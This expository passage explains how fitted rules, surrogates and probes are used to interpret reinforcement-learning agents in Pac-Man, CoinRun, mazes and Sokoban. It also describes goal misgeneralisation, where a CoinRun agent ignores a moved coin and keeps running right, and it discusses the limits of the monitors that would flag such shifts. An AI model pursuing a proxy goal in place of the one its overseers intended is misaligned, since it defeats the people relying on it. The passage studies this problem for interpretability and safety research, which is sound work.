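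Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, test this kind of assumption with a method called LEGIBLE. They applied it to six levels of Pac-Man, training five networks for each with DQN, an algorithm that learns action values. The networks' inputs include the direction of the nearest food, the distance to each ghost and whether Pac-Man can move in each direction. The method works as follows:

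1. Let the network play 600 episodes, and record its observations and actions.
2. For each action, fit rules for when the network takes it and separate rules for when it avoids it. An action counts as avoided in a state if the network gives it the lowest value.
3. Discard rules that are less than 90% accurate or apply in less than 1% of cases.
4. Rotate each remaining rule by 90 degrees three times. For example, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also becomes a rule for east, south and west.
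5. Let the network play 250 episodes with the original rule and its three rotations in force. If the rules that apply call for exactly one action, Pac-Man takes it. Otherwise, the program blocks the actions to be avoided, and Pac-Man takes the highest-valued action that is left.
6. Compare the return with that of the network playing alone.

The idea behind step 4 comes from software testing. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 21 can still check a program by comparing its answer with 21 times its answer for 20. Similarly, a tester doesn't need to know the best move in a Pac-Man position to know that if the board is rotated, the best move should rotate with it.

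The rules in step 5 change the game only where the network would have broken one of them. If the return rises, the network must have been breaking at least one rule in a way that lowered its return, which Tappler and colleagues call a weakness. If the return doesn't rise, we learn much less, because the network may already follow all four rules, it may break them where this makes no difference, or the rotated rules may be poor.

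The table shows the averages for each level. To make the random rules, the program took lengths, the mix of actions to take and avoid, and feature values from the fitted rules, then combined them at random instead of rotating a fitted rule.

| Level | Rule sets that raised the return | Random rule sets that did | Return, network alone | Return, selected rules enforced | Return after twice the training |
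|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% | 1% | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Small, no power dots | 11% | 3% | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| Medium | 8% | 4% | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| Medium, no power dots | 9% | 0% | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
| Original size | 16% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Original size, no power dots | 14% | 3% | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |

The researchers tested about 100 rule sets per network and counted an increase in return only if it was significant at the 5% level. A few rule sets would pass this test by chance, but chance can't easily explain 14 in 100, especially since random rules rarely passed. Enforcing a combination of the successful sets raised the return by 20% to 52%. Doubling the training changed it by -6% to 2%, so more training of the same kind didn't remove the weaknesses.

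One of the successful rules was not to go north if there is a wall to the north and the nearest food isn't in that direction. Walking into a wall costs a point and leaves Pac-Man where he is, so the equivalent rule is safe in all four directions. But in the original-size level, some of the rules fitted for other directions had extra conditions. In one, the network avoids walking west into a wall if the nearest food is to the south and the nearest power dot isn't to the west. Someone who read only the rule for north would credit the network with a more general habit than the evidence supports.

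The test doesn't fully isolate the failure to generalise, because each rule set includes the original rule. That rule can be wrong in up to 10% of cases, so enforcing it might raise the return by correcting the network's lapses in the original direction. Enforcing only the three rotations would exclude this explanation. A reader who only wants to describe the network could ignore the return and count how often the network obeys the rule in each direction. This would reveal departures from the rule whether or not they lower the return.

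In five simulated driving tasks, researchers extended rules about one nearby vehicle to other vehicles, and rules about the left lane to the right lane. The extended rules raised the return in 5% to 16% of tests, but random rules did so more often in three of the five tasks, in up to 24% of tests. A higher return therefore shows that the network was choosing poor actions where the rules applied, but not that it had learned a good habit elsewhere and failed to extend it.

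*ORCAID* adapts the test to actions that are numbers. Each of its rules consists of a condition and a formula for the action. To mirror a rule, the program reverses the sign of one or more features in the condition and keeps the formula. It then enforces the mirrored rule for 500 episodes and compares the return with 1,500 episodes of the network alone, using a statistical test that allows for the number of rules tried. The table gives the results for mirroring one rule along one feature:

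| Task | Runs in which a mirrored rule raised the return | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 89% | 5.8% |
| Balancing a pole | 33% | 15% |
| Balancing two linked poles | 50% | 4.6% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0% | - |
| Swimmer | 100% | 2.5% |
| Hopper | 100% | 5.8% |
| Half-cheetah | 100% | 2.9% |

The program tried 25 random choices of rule and feature on a small list and moved on to larger lists if none of them helped, so each run had several chances to find an increase. The researchers left out two other tasks because the networks already played them optimally, so no enforced rule could raise the return. An optimal network can still treat mirror images differently, for example by always going up when up and right are equally good, and this test would not detect that.

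The mirrored rules also may not always describe equivalent situations. The swimmer is a chain of segments with two joints. In the paper's example, a rule applies if 0.7 times the angle of the second joint, plus some smaller terms, exceeds 0.4. The mirrored rule changes 0.7 to -0.7 and keeps the other terms the same. But a mirrored swimmer has both joints bent the other way, so the terms for the first joint's angle and speed should change sign too. If enforcing this rule raises the return, the network may be acting better in that region, but this doesn't show that it had failed to learn a symmetry.

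A surrogate can also stop matching its network in new situations, as the coordinate trees for the key-and-door task did on grids of other sizes. It can even do better than the network. If a network has learned to go right wherever the coin is, the surrogate "step towards the coin" will match it as long as the coin is on the right, and outperform it when the coin is elsewhere. Testing a surrogate on new kinds of states therefore requires querying the network on them too, because the surrogate's success doesn't show whether the network would succeed.

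### From a rule to a goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether a policy that was rewarded only for reaching coins, and that reaches them, has coins as its goal. They used CoinRun, a platform game that a network plays from screen images. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. A program generates the levels, so the network can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

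After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in the new levels but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one training rewarded.

Rules fitted to the training levels could not have revealed this, for the reason already seen in the ghost-and-coin game. The coin was always on the right, so "jump over obstacles, otherwise move towards the coin" would have the same fidelity as "jump over obstacles, otherwise move right". A more sophisticated analysis of the same records would not help either. Langosco and colleagues describe how to infer a goal from behaviour using Bayes' rule. For two possible goals, getting the coin and moving right, the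 rule gives:

```
P(coin | records)      P(records | coin)      P(coin)
------------------  =  ------------------  ×  --------
P(right | records)     P(records | right)     P(right)
```

The last fraction is how likely one goal seemed relative to the other before anyone looked at the records. The middle fraction is how well one goal predicts the records relative to the other, and it equals 1 if both goals lead to the same moves in every training level. In that case, someone who first thought the coin was four times as likely as the other goal would still think so after a million records.

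Moving the coin makes the two goals predict different moves, but the results still need a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained with the coin on the right got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent that runs through a level will often touch the coin by accident, so the trained agent's score doesn't show that it was usually aiming for the coin. The paper suggests that the trained agent's 3.63-point advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, calculating how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin.

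A little variety in training can change the goal an agent appears to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the main result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

But some variety in training doesn't guarantee that a policy has learned the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, always placing it in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, and these agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location unless the region was quite large.

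Even after the coin test, several goals may still fit the agent's behaviour. The agent might be running to the wall at the end of the level, not simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "move right" over "move to the wall".

The network also includes a critic, which is trained alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. In the permeable-wall levels, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop there. In a separate test with 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible.

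Priorities in a fitted list can mislead in the same way. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest gives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. A list fitted there might put "go to the key" above "go to the chest", and a reader would probably infer that the agent collects keys in order to open chests. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The training records could not show whether the agent sought keys only to open chests, because collecting every key was a good strategy in those levels either way.

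A policy may also be following a simple habit rather than pursuing a goal. An agent that holds down the right button and jumps over obstacles would do much of what the CoinRun agent does. The maze results are better evidence of a goal, because the route to the corner differs from maze to maze, so no fixed series of moves would get there every time.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to estimate how likely it is that a policy is seeking a goal, and try it on a small grid. They compare a path's probability for agents that head for a particular square, averaged over all squares, with its probability under a wide range of arbitrary policies. A path to where the goal used to be was about 8 million times as probable for the goal-seeking agents. Another policy had memorised one route and got lost when its starting point moved. Its path was more probable under the arbitrary policies, which left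 a 7% probability that it was seeking a goal. The researchers caution that the calculation is impractical in large environments and depends on which goals one considers likely beforehand.

"Goal" in this work means a pattern of behaviour, and the researchers don't claim that the network contains a representation of the upper right corner. To support a claim about such a goal, an experimenter needs situations in which the candidate goals require different moves. Some of these situations should also block the usual route, so that an agent with a goal has to find another way.

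### From a rule to a mechanism

Tappler and colleagues also used fitted rules to explain a difference between two kinds of Pac-Man agent. Agents trained with PPO chased ghosts so aggressively that they often ran into ones that weren't scared, meaning that no power dot had made them edible. The researchers counted how often the fitted rules mention ghosts at all and how often they mention whether a ghost is scared:

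| Level | Any mention of ghosts, DQN | Any mention of ghosts, PPO | Whether a ghost is scared, DQN | Whether a ghost is scared, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82% | 78% | 60% | 21% |
| Medium | 72% | 67% | 45% | 24% |
| Original size | 62% | 50% | 13% | 5% |

The researchers conclude that the PPO policies take ghosts into account about as often as the DQN policies do, but rarely take into account whether the ghosts are scared. This fits the collisions, but the researchers are inferring what the network responds to from the rules. The rule learner may leave out a feature that the network uses, for example because another feature predicts the action almost as well. In the original-size level, the DQN rules rarely mention scared ghosts either. A direct test would switch a nearby ghost between scared and dangerous, keep everything else the same, and count how often each network changes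 its move. This would show whether the network responds to the feature, but not how it uses it.

How a network reaches its decision is harder to establish from behaviour alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The network has no explicit model of the game to plan with, but it behaves as if it were planning. Networks of this type play Sokoban very well, and they do better with extra time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues point out that complex rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

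Under one definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A log of observations and actions can't show whether any of this happens, because the network does three rounds of internal computation before each move and the log records only the observation and the move.

The researchers therefore looked for signs of a plan in the network's internal memory. For each square of the board, they asked two questions:

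- From which direction will the agent next enter this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

The possible answers to each question are the four directions and "never". The correct answers are known only after the episode ends, so a network whose memory contains them must have information about its own future moves.

To find out, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict an answer from weighted sums of the network's activations. The smallest probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer and had 160 adjustable numbers. They kept the probes simple because a powerful classifier might compute the agent's route itself, in which case its success would not be evidence about the network. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. For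 comparison, they trained similar probes on the raw contents of the board.

The agent never enters many of the squares or pushes a box off them, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore scored each probe by averaging its F1 scores for the five possible answers. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input made a big difference for the board probes but hardly any for the activation probes. This suggests that the network stores its forecast for a square at the matching position in its memory.

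The predictions for a whole board mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. Bush and colleagues also show how these paths changed as the network computed. In one example, a route that looked easy was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. Other paths grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The researchers compare this process to a search that works from both ends at once. These examples describe selected boards qualitatively, but they concern steps that a list of moves does not record.

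Successful probes don't show that the network uses the information, since it could store a forecast of its moves without using it to choose them. So the researchers changed the stored plans and report that they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different ones. This is evidence that the plans affect the agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar evidence when they changed a Sokoban network's moves by overwriting parts of its memory.

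In every recorded puzzle, a network that had memorised a huge number of board patterns could make the same moves as the one being studied. Examining their activations could tell the two apart, and testing them on a new kind of puzzle where the memorised patterns don't work might too.

Looking inside a network has limits too. Bush and colleagues chose their two questions in advance, so the probes could find only what the researchers thought to look for. They also studied one network trained on one game, so their results don't show that another Sokoban player plans, even if its moves are similar.

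### When matching behaviour is enough

Many uses of a surrogate don't require knowing the network's mechanism or goals. Farooq and Iqbal used trees to estimate how often their drones would collide, and the estimates were close to those from simulations with the original networks. Tappler and colleagues raised the returns of their Pac-Man networks without knowing how the networks chose their moves. If the rules replace the network, as *ORCAID* suggests they could, the network's mechanism no longer matters, and the rules themselves can be checked against safety requirements.

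If a game is small enough, an experimenter can check a surrogate in every position and guarantee its predictions. Suppose a policy for the ghost-and-coin game depends only on the current position and always takes its top action. A surrogate that matches it in all 112,896 positions will predict every future move in that game, however the network works. The guarantee includes coins on the left and ghosts from below, since the experimenter has checked those positions too, but it doesn't extend to a larger board or a second ghost.

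In most games, the experimenter can check only a sample. If a surrogate matches the policy throughout 300 independent held-back episodes, we can be 95% confident that it would deviate in no more than about 1% of episodes, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no deviations (0.99^300 = 0.049). This is often good enough for forecasting, but the figure applies only to episodes of the same kind. In CoinRun, the rule "jump over obstacles, otherwise move towards the coin" might pass this test on the training levels but fail to match the policy on most levels where the coin is elsewhere.

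Anyone who relies on such a surrogate therefore needs a way to detect when the game has moved outside the tested range. A simple monitor could compare each new state with the log and raise an alarm if, for example, the coin is to the agent's left and no record has it there. This would have worked in the modified CoinRun levels if the log included the coin's position, but a monitor that tracked only obstacles and enemies would not have raised an alarm when the agent ran past the coin.
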